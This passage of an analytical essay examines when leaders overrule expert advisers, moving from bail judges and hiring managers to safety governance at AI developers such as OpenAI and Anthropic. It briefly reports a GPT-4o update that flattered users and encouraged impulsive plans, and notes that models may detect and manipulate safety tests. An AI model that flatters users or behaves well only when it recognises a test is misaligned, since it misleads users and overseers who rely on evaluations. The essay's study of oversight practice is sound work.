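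The weaker judges also overreacted after hearing the case of a defendant arrested for a serious violent crime while on release from an earlier charge. Over the next four shifts, their release rate for unrelated defendants fell by 5.6 percentage points, while the better judges' rate hardly changed after such cases. The earlier case gave them almost no information about the next defendant, and misconduct did not clearly fall as a result. Across all the judges, the release rate dropped by 10 points for non-white defendants and by less than one point for white defendants.

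In a survey of 28 of the judges, the weaker ones gave more weight to race when deciding whether to set cash bail, while the better ones gave more weight to mental health, addiction and what the defendant could afford. These findings are only suggestive, because the groups are small and the researchers did not vary what the judges knew.

Public attention doesn't seem to make judges better at deciding when to override algorithmic advice. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2024), in *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High*, found that just before the vote, judges facing re-election were much more likely to follow advice to detain high-risk defendants. They returned to their usual behavior soon afterwards, and misconduct rates changed little.

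A recommendation can also change decisions without changing anyone's mind about the facts. Albright, in *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, studied a natural experiment in which bail judges received recommendations in some cases but not in others. Lenient recommendations raised the rate of lenient decisions by 30–40% in borderline cases. Albright thinks that recommendations change the consequences judges face for certain decisions, presumably because a judge who followed the advice can more easily defend the decision if the defendant commits a crime. Officials with a staff memo on file may feel the same pressure, in which case some of their agreement with staff is self-protection.

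### Managers who overrode a hiring test

*Discretion in Hiring* (Hoffman, Kahn and Li, 2015) covers 15 companies that hire people for simple jobs similar to data entry or call-centre work. An outside firm sold the companies an online test that rated each applicant green (best), yellow or red. Managers saw the rating but could hire anyone they liked. After the companies introduced the test, 445 managers hired about 91,000 people from 400,000 applicants.

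The researchers judged hires mainly by how long they stayed. Half of the workers who left did so within 99 days, and these quick departures were expensive because new hires spent their first weeks in paid training. The companies introduced the test at different locations at different times, which let the researchers compare workers hired with and without it. Those hired with the test stayed about 25% longer, so the test provided useful information.

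Hoffman and his co-authors counted an exception whenever a manager hired a yellow applicant over a green one, or a red applicant over a yellow or green one. Because some managers had few green applicants to choose from, the researchers divided each manager's count by the largest number of exceptions that manager could have made. The resulting rate averaged 22%.

Among managers at the same location with similar applicants, those whose exception rate was one standard deviation higher hired people who stayed about 6% less time. If managers had made exceptions only when they knew something useful, those who made more of them should have ended up with better workers. The test also helped less at locations where managers made more exceptions.

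A few of the applicants whom managers passed over got a job at the same company in a later month, so the study has some direct evidence of how long they stayed. Passed-over green applicants stayed about 4% longer than the yellow ones hired ahead of them, a difference small enough to be chance. The results were clearer when managers had chosen red applicants. The green applicants they had passed over stayed about 14% longer than the reds, and the yellow ones about 12% longer.

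The data did not include job offers, so some apparent exceptions may be cases where green applicants had turned down an offer. The result held in groups with at least as many green applicants as vacancies, so refusals are less likely to be the whole explanation. Managers might also have been choosing people who would work faster before they left, but there was no sign of this in the six companies that recorded output per hour.

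These results don't show that every exception was a mistake, because the study's design would not reveal whether a manager who makes three exceptions a year was right about all of them. Hoffman and colleagues also warn that a manager's judgement may be more valuable in skilled jobs with complicated tasks. In the bail study, judges who overrode the algorithm more often were no worse than those who did so less often, so how often someone overrides is not a reliable sign of whether they should.

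### How far this applies to commissioners and agency heads

Bail judges and hiring managers make the same kind of decision hundreds of times, and the result of each is usually clear within months. A mistake can seriously harm the defendant or applicant but does little harm to the wider public. Commissioners make far fewer decisions and have months to think about each one, so they may well do better than a judge with a five-minute hearing. They also face more pressure from politicians and industry, which could make them do worse.

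The bail and hiring studies also compared people with formulas, not with expert staff. The points system in the bail study didn't account for a defendant's addiction, so a judge who noticed it had an advantage. A commissioner seldom knows more about a reactor than the engineers who wrote the file, although some officials have their own sources, as Federal Reserve policymakers do when they talk to businesses. But a formula treats identical cases identically, while staff sometimes don't. The studies could therefore make overruling staff look worse than it is, because much of what the weaker judges lacked was the formula's consistency, or better than it is, because staff know more than a formula does.

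Doctors who depart from medical guidelines are a closer comparison in one respect, because experts write the guidelines. Angelova and colleagues cite two studies that point in different directions. Abaluck and colleagues (2021) found that most departures from guidelines for a heart rhythm disorder were not justified by how much patients stood to benefit, and that many doctors' decisions were no better than random. Finkelstein and colleagues (2022) found that doctors and their close relatives were less likely than other patients to follow guidelines on medicines, perhaps because they knew when the guidelines didn't apply.

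The bail study has a little evidence about human staff. Pretrial officers interviewed defendants and, in about 10% of cases, added a warning to the report, for example that a defendant seemed dangerous to others. These warnings did predict misconduct. Weaker judges were much more likely to release these defendants despite the warnings than judges who improved on the algorithm.

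## Overruling safety staff at AI developers and in AI regulation

Most of the staff in the earlier cases worked for governments and advised on other people's products. At an AI developer, the people who judge whether a new model is dangerous are employed by the company that wants to sell it, and the person who can overrule them is usually its chief executive. The companies wrote most of the rules for these decisions and can change them.

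### Who can overrule whom

OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, tests its most capable models for dangers such as helping someone build a biological weapon or attack computer systems. Under the April 2025 version of its *Preparedness Framework*, the results go to a Safety Advisory Group. The group judges whether a model has reached the High or Critical danger threshold and whether the safeguards are strong enough, and recommends what to do. The chief executive, or someone the chief executive designates, makes the decision and can accept any remaining risk. Leaders can also decide without the group. The board's Safety and Security Committee can review decisions, and the board can reverse them.

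The leaders who receive the group's advice also appoint its chair and its members, who serve one-year terms. The chair makes the final decision when the group needs one, so the chief executive could receive a single recommendation even when the members disagree. A leader who often disagreed with the group could change its membership instead of overruling it, and outsiders would see no override.

The board may also find its formal power hard to use. In November 2023 an earlier OpenAI board dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, saying that he had not been consistently candid with it. More than 700 of the company's roughly 770 employees threatened to leave, and he was back within a week. The episode showed that a board can struggle to enforce a decision that most of the staff oppose, although the dispute was not about a particular safety recommendation.

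*On OpenAI’s Preparedness Framework*, a commentary on the framework's first version, proposed that several internal groups should each have to approve a risky release. It cited the space shuttle Challenger, which broke up after launch in 1986, killing seven people. Engineers had warned that the cold could stop the booster's seals from working, and a veto would have saved the crew. At the NRC, however, a staff veto would have led to filters on 31 reactors, and two years later the staff no longer recommended them. Giving safety staff a veto makes most sense if wrongly delaying a model does far less harm than wrongly releasing one, which is a judgement about values as well as about the staff's accuracy.

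Under the version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) that took effect in July, experts at the company, which makes the Claude models, draft a Risk Report every three to six months and collect criticism from colleagues. The chief executive and a Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of carrying out the policy, then decide together whether the assessment is adequate and whether to go ahead. The policy's governance rules include no procedure for a disagreement between them. The board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust receive the report, the decision and the internal criticism afterwards. The Trust is a body of outsiders that elects board members. Anthropic designed it to insulate the trustees from any financial interest in the company, according to a passage quoted in *Anthropic’s Responsible Scaling Policy and Long-Term Benefit Trust*.

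The board and the Trust have to approve the report themselves when Anthropic's case for going ahead depends heavily on marginal risk, the argument that its models add little danger because other companies' models are already dangerous. Anthropic introduced this rule after dropping a pledge to stop training if a model's capabilities outran the company's ability to make it safe. An executive told TIME that unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead", according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*. The company argues that if careful developers paused, the least careful would set the pace. That may be true, but a company eager to release a model would also find this argument the most convenient, so it makes sense to require a second approval here.

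OpenAI's framework also allows the company to weaken its safeguards if a rival releases a dangerous model without comparable ones. OpenAI must then acknowledge the change publicly and keep its safeguards more protective than the rival's, but it makes the decision through its ordinary process.

Google DeepMind has published less about how it resolves internal disagreements. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, an early comparison of three developers, found that all three had set conditions for halting development and intended to explore oversight by boards or outsiders. Under Google DeepMind's February 2025 framework, plans for dealing with a dangerous model went to internal councils for approval, but the framework did not name one person with the final say. The company issued version 3.1 of the framework in April 2026.

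The European Union's AI Act set up a scientific panel of independent experts, who can send the European Commission a "qualified alert" if they suspect that a general-purpose AI model poses a concrete risk across the Union. The Commission may then investigate, ask the company to restrict or withdraw the model, and fine it for refusing, but an alert does not oblige the Commission to act. The panel can send an alert without being asked, whereas FDA advisory committees mostly answer the questions the agency chooses to put to them. If an alert became public and the Commission took no action, researchers would have an unusually clear override to study.

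American officials have used stronger powers with less public explanation. A June 2026 executive order called for a voluntary system in which the government could examine top models for up to 30 days before release. According to an October 2026 analysis in Lawfare, the Commerce Department used export controls on 12 June to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models, which became available again on 1 July. The Information reported in November that the administration was refusing to release information about the system. Without that information, outsiders can't tell whether officials followed the government's technical evaluators, overruled them or never consulted them.

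### A flattering update and a school shooting

On 25 April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, the main model behind ChatGPT at the time. The update had done well in automated tests and in a trial with a small share of users, but some of the expert testers who try out models before launch had said that its behaviour felt slightly off. OpenAI released it because the users had liked it. The new version flattered people and encouraged their anger and impulsive plans, and the company began to withdraw it three days later. The following week, OpenAI wrote that launching it had been "the wrong call".

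This case has a clearer result than almost any of the regulatory ones, because the outcome was known within days and OpenAI agreed that it had been wrong to discount its testers' warning. But the testers had not predicted flattery, and OpenAI had no launch test for it. Their feeling that something was off would have fit many failures, so it deserves less credit than a specific forecast. Nobody outside the company knows how often testers have said the same about updates that caused no trouble.

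The evidence for launching the update was also weaker than it looked. OpenAI had trained the update partly on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, then took users' approval in the trial as a sign that it was good. The trial therefore mostly measured what the training had already rewarded, while the testers' judgement was more independent. OpenAI said afterwards that it would let concerns about a model's behaviour block a launch even without numbers to support them.

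The case of Tumbler Ridge, a town in British Columbia, is much harder to judge. In June 2025 OpenAI's automated system flagged the account of Jesse Van Rootselaar, who had described scenarios of gun violence to ChatGPT. About a dozen employees reviewed the conversations and some recommended contacting the Canadian police, but the company's leaders decided against it, according to The Next Web (2026). OpenAI closed the account. On 10 February 2026 Van Rootselaar, who was 18, opened fire at a family home and then at the town's secondary school, killing eight people and wounding 27. MCAC's *RCMP confirm police were contacted about Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT* (2026) records that OpenAI contacted the police after the attack. In April Altman apologised to the town for not alerting the police.

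Public knowledge of the internal debate comes mainly from one Wall Street Journal report, and summaries of it differ on who made the decision. Christian's *OpenAI Flagged a Mass Shooter’s Troubling Conversations With ChatGPT Before the Incident* describes employees urging leaders to warn the police and leaders refusing. The Decoder's *OpenAI staff debated alerting Canadian police about violent ChatGPT logs* also attributes the decision to management. But Fortune's *Sam Altman apologizes to Canadian town OpenAI failed to alert police* (2026) describes a group of staff who debated the question and decided against warning the police themselves, which would mean that leaders did not overrule them.

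If leaders did overrule staff, the two sides may still have agreed about the danger. According to *Before Tumbler Ridge, Reporting Suggests OpenAI Made a Choice*, by Edelson, a law firm acting against the company, OpenAI's rule was to contact the police only about "an imminent and credible risk of serious physical harm to others". OpenAI also worried about distressing young people by sending officers to their homes too often. These are arguments about how likely an attack must be to justify a report. If an unnecessary police visit does a thousandth as much harm as an attack, and a visit would always prevent the attack, reporting is worthwhile when the chance of an attack is above 1 in 1,000. If police would prevent only one attack in ten, the chance must be above 1 in 100. OpenAI later said it would have reported the account under its revised rules, so it has lowered its threshold.

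Suppose instead that the dispute was about the facts, and that staff put the chance of an attack at 1 in 100 while leaders put it at 1 in 1,000. The shooting would then favour the staff's estimate by 10 to 1. But the public heard about this account because of the shooting. If OpenAI had decided against reporting 1,000 similar accounts, we would expect about one attack under the leaders' estimate and about ten under the staff's. Judging which estimate was better requires knowing how many accounts staff wanted to report and the company didn't, and what those users went on to do. OpenAI could at least count the accounts, but it has not published the number.

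### Warnings that did not come true

In February 2019 OpenAI held back the full version of GPT-2, an early text generator, because it feared that people would use it to mass-produce fake news and spam. Leaders and researchers had agreed on the delay, so the best-known false alarm in AI safety did not involve overruling staff. OpenAI released larger versions in stages and the full model that November, reporting that it had seen no strong evidence of misuse. Text generators did become useful to spammers and propagandists, but only after the models had improved a great deal. The episode suggests that people who work on AI safety can overestimate how soon a danger will arrive.

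A closer match is the original launch of GPT-4o in May 2024. That July, the Washington Post reported that members of OpenAI's safety team had felt pressured to finish their tests for catastrophic risks within about a week. The company said it had not cut corners but acknowledged that the launch had been stressful for its teams. The model has not caused any of the catastrophes the team was testing for. Families have since sued OpenAI over the suicides of people who had used GPT-4o, but those cases concern a different danger.

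The absence of a catastrophe is very weak evidence that the leaders were right. The staff objected to haste, and most of them presumably thought a disaster unlikely even with rushed tests. If they put the chance at 1% and leaders put it at 0.1%, the absence of a disaster favours the leaders' estimate by a likelihood ratio of less than 1.01 to 1. There appears to be no public case in which an AI developer overruled a specific, recorded prediction by its safety staff and the prediction then proved wrong. Such cases have probably happened, but companies have little reason to publicise them and journalists have little reason to look for them.

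OpenAI's August 2026 warning about its Astra model is an example of a warning that could be checked. On 7 August, the company announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out that Astra had reached the Critical threshold for cyberattacks. On 1 September, after more tests, it concluded in *Path to Astra* that the model had reached the threshold, meaning that with the right tools, Astra could find and exploit unknown security flaws in many well-protected systems without human guidance.

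The company's leaders seem to have acted on the early warning. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes a two-week pause in one kind of training for its latest models, while its largest planned training run remained on hold. It cites the Astra findings and a security incident involving Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models. OpenAI estimated that its new monitoring used about 20% as much computing power as the work it monitored. The delays and extra computing show that commercial pressure doesn't always decide the outcome. But the posts don't include the Safety Advisory Group's recommendation, so the pause could have been longer or shorter than its members wanted.

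Some staff have left because they think their companies are too reckless. Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon resigned in September 2026, warning that AI could cause human extinction and that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI was acting responsibly, according to the Center for AI Safety's newsletter. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, put the risk of extinction within a decade at more than 10%, though he judged current models low-risk. David Robinson, who had led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, had left by early October and called the company's culture "broken". According to Digital Market Reports, OpenAI replied that it was strengthening its controls and that it slows down when necessary.

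Like the survey answers from FDA and nuclear staff, these departures are evidence that some well-informed people are unhappy. As reported, the complaints concern the companies' general conduct rather than a particular decision, so later events can't easily confirm or refute them. Hubinger's two statements show why someone can be very worried about AI and still support a given release.

### How far to trust the experts

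Safety researchers often disagree with one another. In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) asked experienced researchers to pick the better proposal from pairs of AI safety research proposals. They estimated that a human researcher would match the expert labels on 77% of the 92 pairs in the final set. The best AI model matched 60%, and guessing would match 50%.

The 77% figure comes after two steps that raised agreement. The researchers discussed their disagreements before revising their scores, and Baig and colleagues kept only labels in which the researchers reported strong confidence. Researchers making snap judgements on a random set of proposals would probably agree less. But the researchers also had little time. One reader calculated in the comments under *TASTE* on the forum LessWrong that they had spent about ten minutes on each proposal, whereas a safety team may study a model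 for weeks.

Agreement is also different from accuracy, as it was for the FDA and its panels. If two researchers each picked the better proposal 87% of the time and made independent mistakes, they would agree on 77% of pairs of proposals. Two researchers with the same blind spots could agree just as often but be right much less often.

In *InsightPro* (2026), three experts scored 72 research ideas, most of them from outside AI safety, on six qualities. The average correlation between their scores was 0.57, where 1 means perfect agreement. They agreed least about soundness, which is arguably closest to what a safety reviewer has to judge. Averaging makes such scores more reliable. If the experts were interchangeable, the average of three people's scores would have a correlation of about 0.8 with the average of another three. A chief executive who overrules one worried employee may therefore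 be rejecting an unreliable judgment, but a panel's judgment is much more reliable if its members reached their views separately. This advantage shrinks if they discuss the case first and adopt the chair's opinion.

Neither study is about decisions to release a model, and the noise also affects the judgments of leaders, who usually have less time to review the evidence. Leaders may know something the staff don't, such as what rivals are about to release. That could matter a lot in deciding whether to release a model, but it has little bearing on whether the company's own model can help someone make a weapon.

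Staff and leaders can also be wrong together, as the Federal Reserve's economists and rate-setters were in 2021. At an AI developer, both rely on the same tests of the model. Anthropic warns that AI systems may increasingly be able to detect and manipulate testing. If a model behaves well only because it has recognised a test, the safety team and the chief executive will see the same reassuring results, and their agreement will not show that the model is safe.

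The largest difference from the earlier cases is the staff's financial stake. Ethics rules restrict FDA and NRC employees from owning shares in the companies they regulate, but employees at AI developers usually own part of theirs. When OpenAI's staff threatened to leave in 2023, many were about to sell shares in a deal that valued the company at about $86 billion. A safety researcher who asks for a delay may be arguing against their own financial interest, which makes the warning more credible than the same warning from a regulator's engineer. For the same reason, a researcher's silence is less reassuring. Many people take these jobs because they worry about AI, however, and they may be quicker than others to see danger, which may partly offset these effects.

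Leaders have the same interest on a larger scale and also hear directly from investors and customers. This makes some of their overrides suspect, but it doesn't show that the decisions were wrong. Kenneth Clarke was facing an election when he rejected the Bank of England's advice, but his forecast was not obviously worse than the Bank's.

### Which practices would help

Five practices could make overrides at AI developers easier to judge later. The table shows how close OpenAI and Anthropic come to each.

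| Practice | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Writing down probabilities before a decision | Estimates the probability of some harms; publishes risk tiers | Publishes an overall risk assessment, with no number required |
| Publishing the reasons for an override | Publishes its reasons for a release, but has not promised to publish the advisory group's advice | Publishes Risk Reports; sends internal criticism to the board and Trust |
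| Keeping forecasts separate from choices | The same group assesses the risk and recommends a decision | The same two people approve the assessment and make the decision |
| Protecting dissent | Investigates reported breaches of its framework | Accepts anonymous reports of breaches and bans retaliation |
| Scoring decisions later | No regular scoring | Reviews some past decisions and grades its progress on safety goals |

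**Probabilities.** The Federal Reserve is the only institution in the earlier cases where researchers could compare decision-makers with staff over many years, because both groups there had written down numbers. Dissent forms at the NRC, on which staff rate an issue's significance only as high, medium or low, have not allowed a similar comparison. Even with numbers, it is hard to tell who was right about the risk of a rare disaster, and some of the worst outcomes, such as human extinction, would leave nobody to make the comparison. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which the company wrote partly to meet Californian and European rules, covers the risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage in a single incident. If staff put that risk at 3% for each release and leaders put it at 1%, it would take about 230 releases to tell who was right.

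Developers could instead forecast smaller things, such as whether outside testers will find a way around a safeguard within a month. OpenAI already sets a standard of effectiveness for each safeguard, so its staff would only need to estimate the chance of meeting it. If staff typically said 60% and leaders 20%, eight or nine independent cases would be enough to tell whose forecasts were better, and a company that releases several models a year could collect them quickly. For example, further tests confirmed the Astra warning on 1 September. If one person had put the chance of this at 60% on 7 August and another had put it at 20%, the result would have favoured the first forecast by 3 to 1.

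Being unable to rule something out is a fairly cautious standard, so a leader who rejects it may be disputing the caution rather than the evidence. A written probability would show which one the leader disputes.

Because the FDA published its memos, people could check Janet Woodcock's prediction about eteplirsen against later trials. Tracy Beth Høeg left no memo on Tzield, so nobody will be able to say how accurate her fears were. But officials can also write a forecast to justify a choice they have already made, as the majority on the Riksbank's board apparently did after 2011. Publishing reasons could also push leaders to follow advice mainly to protect themselves, as some bail judges seem to have done when given recommendations.

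OpenAI's framework requires the company to document the advisory group's reasoning, and employees can ask for a summary of its recommendation. The company gives the public its reasons for a release but need not mention that the group disagreed. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* says that developers should have structured safety documents before they continue certain frontier training runs. These documents would record what a company believed at the time, but they would be more useful if they included the objections.

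Anthropic comes closer with its outside reviewers, who see a nearly complete version of the Risk Report and publish any disagreement with its main claims. The policy requires a review only if a model could automate much of AI research and the public version leaves out important information, or if the Trust asks for one. A review the Trust asks for may be private. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* says that the reports let Anthropic signal that it considers the risk from the whole industry unacceptable even when it decides to proceed.

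Under Svensson's division of labour, leaders would accept the staff's risk estimate and decide only whether to take the risk. The Fed's record supports this only while the staff are clearly the better forecasters. A safer rule is therefore for leaders to see the staff's estimate unaltered and record their own beside it.

No developer's published rules seem to require that risk assessment be kept separate from the release decision. OpenAI came nearest in its 2023 framework, in which a dedicated Preparedness team would forecast risks and report to the advisory group. The company disbanded that team in July 2026, according to a Financial Times report described by Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI preparedness team*, but OpenAI says the team still exists. At Anthropic, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer decide both whether the risk assessment is adequate and whether to release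 the model, so they could shape the assessment to fit the decision they want. One rule works against this by requiring the company to acknowledge when a model poses a significant risk in absolute terms, even if it thinks rivals' models make the extra risk small.

The evidence for formal dissent channels is mixed. Few NRC staff use the agency's channel, and Joram Hopenfeld's case took years, but disagreements among FDA reviewers may have led to stronger early warnings on new drugs. AI models can go out of date within months, so a process that took 135 working days, the NRC's goal, would often end after the company had replaced the model.

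AI developers mainly protect staff who report that someone broke the rules. An employee who thinks the company followed every step and still got the risk wrong has fewer options. At Anthropic, such an employee can criticise the Risk Report knowing that the board and the Trust will receive the criticism, which is better than most regulators offer their staff. Anthropic has also promised not to use non-disparagement clauses to stop staff from raising safety concerns. In 2024 journalists reported that OpenAI's exit agreements had threatened employees with the loss of their shares if they criticised the company, and OpenAI then dropped the threat. Since January 2026 a Californian law has protected employees who assess catastrophic risks at large AI developers from retaliation for reporting serious dangers.

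**Scoring judgments afterward.** After the inflation surge, the Federal Reserve's staff examined their own errors and presented the results to the committee that relies on their work, which shows that an institution can review its staff's record without an outside order. The staff's early lead over private forecasters later faded, so a good record on one generation of problems may not hold for the next. This is a particular worry in AI, where a team that judged last year's chatbots well may be worse at judging models that work alone for days.

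Anthropic reviews some of its decisions to use a new model internally, to see whether they still look reasonable in light of new information. Its annual outside review covers only whether the company followed its procedures. OpenAI's governance framework is more promising because it requires the company, when it accepts a risk, to record foreseeable conditions under which its justification might stop holding. Someone could later check whether those conditions had arisen, and how often a justification had failed for reasons the company didn't foresee.

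A fair tally of who was right would have to include both the launches that went well despite staff objections and the models the company held back. AI developers can judge their delays more easily than the FDA can, because they often release a delayed model within months and can see how it behaves. But by then they have usually added safeguards, so a launch without problems could mean that the delay was needed or that it wasn't.
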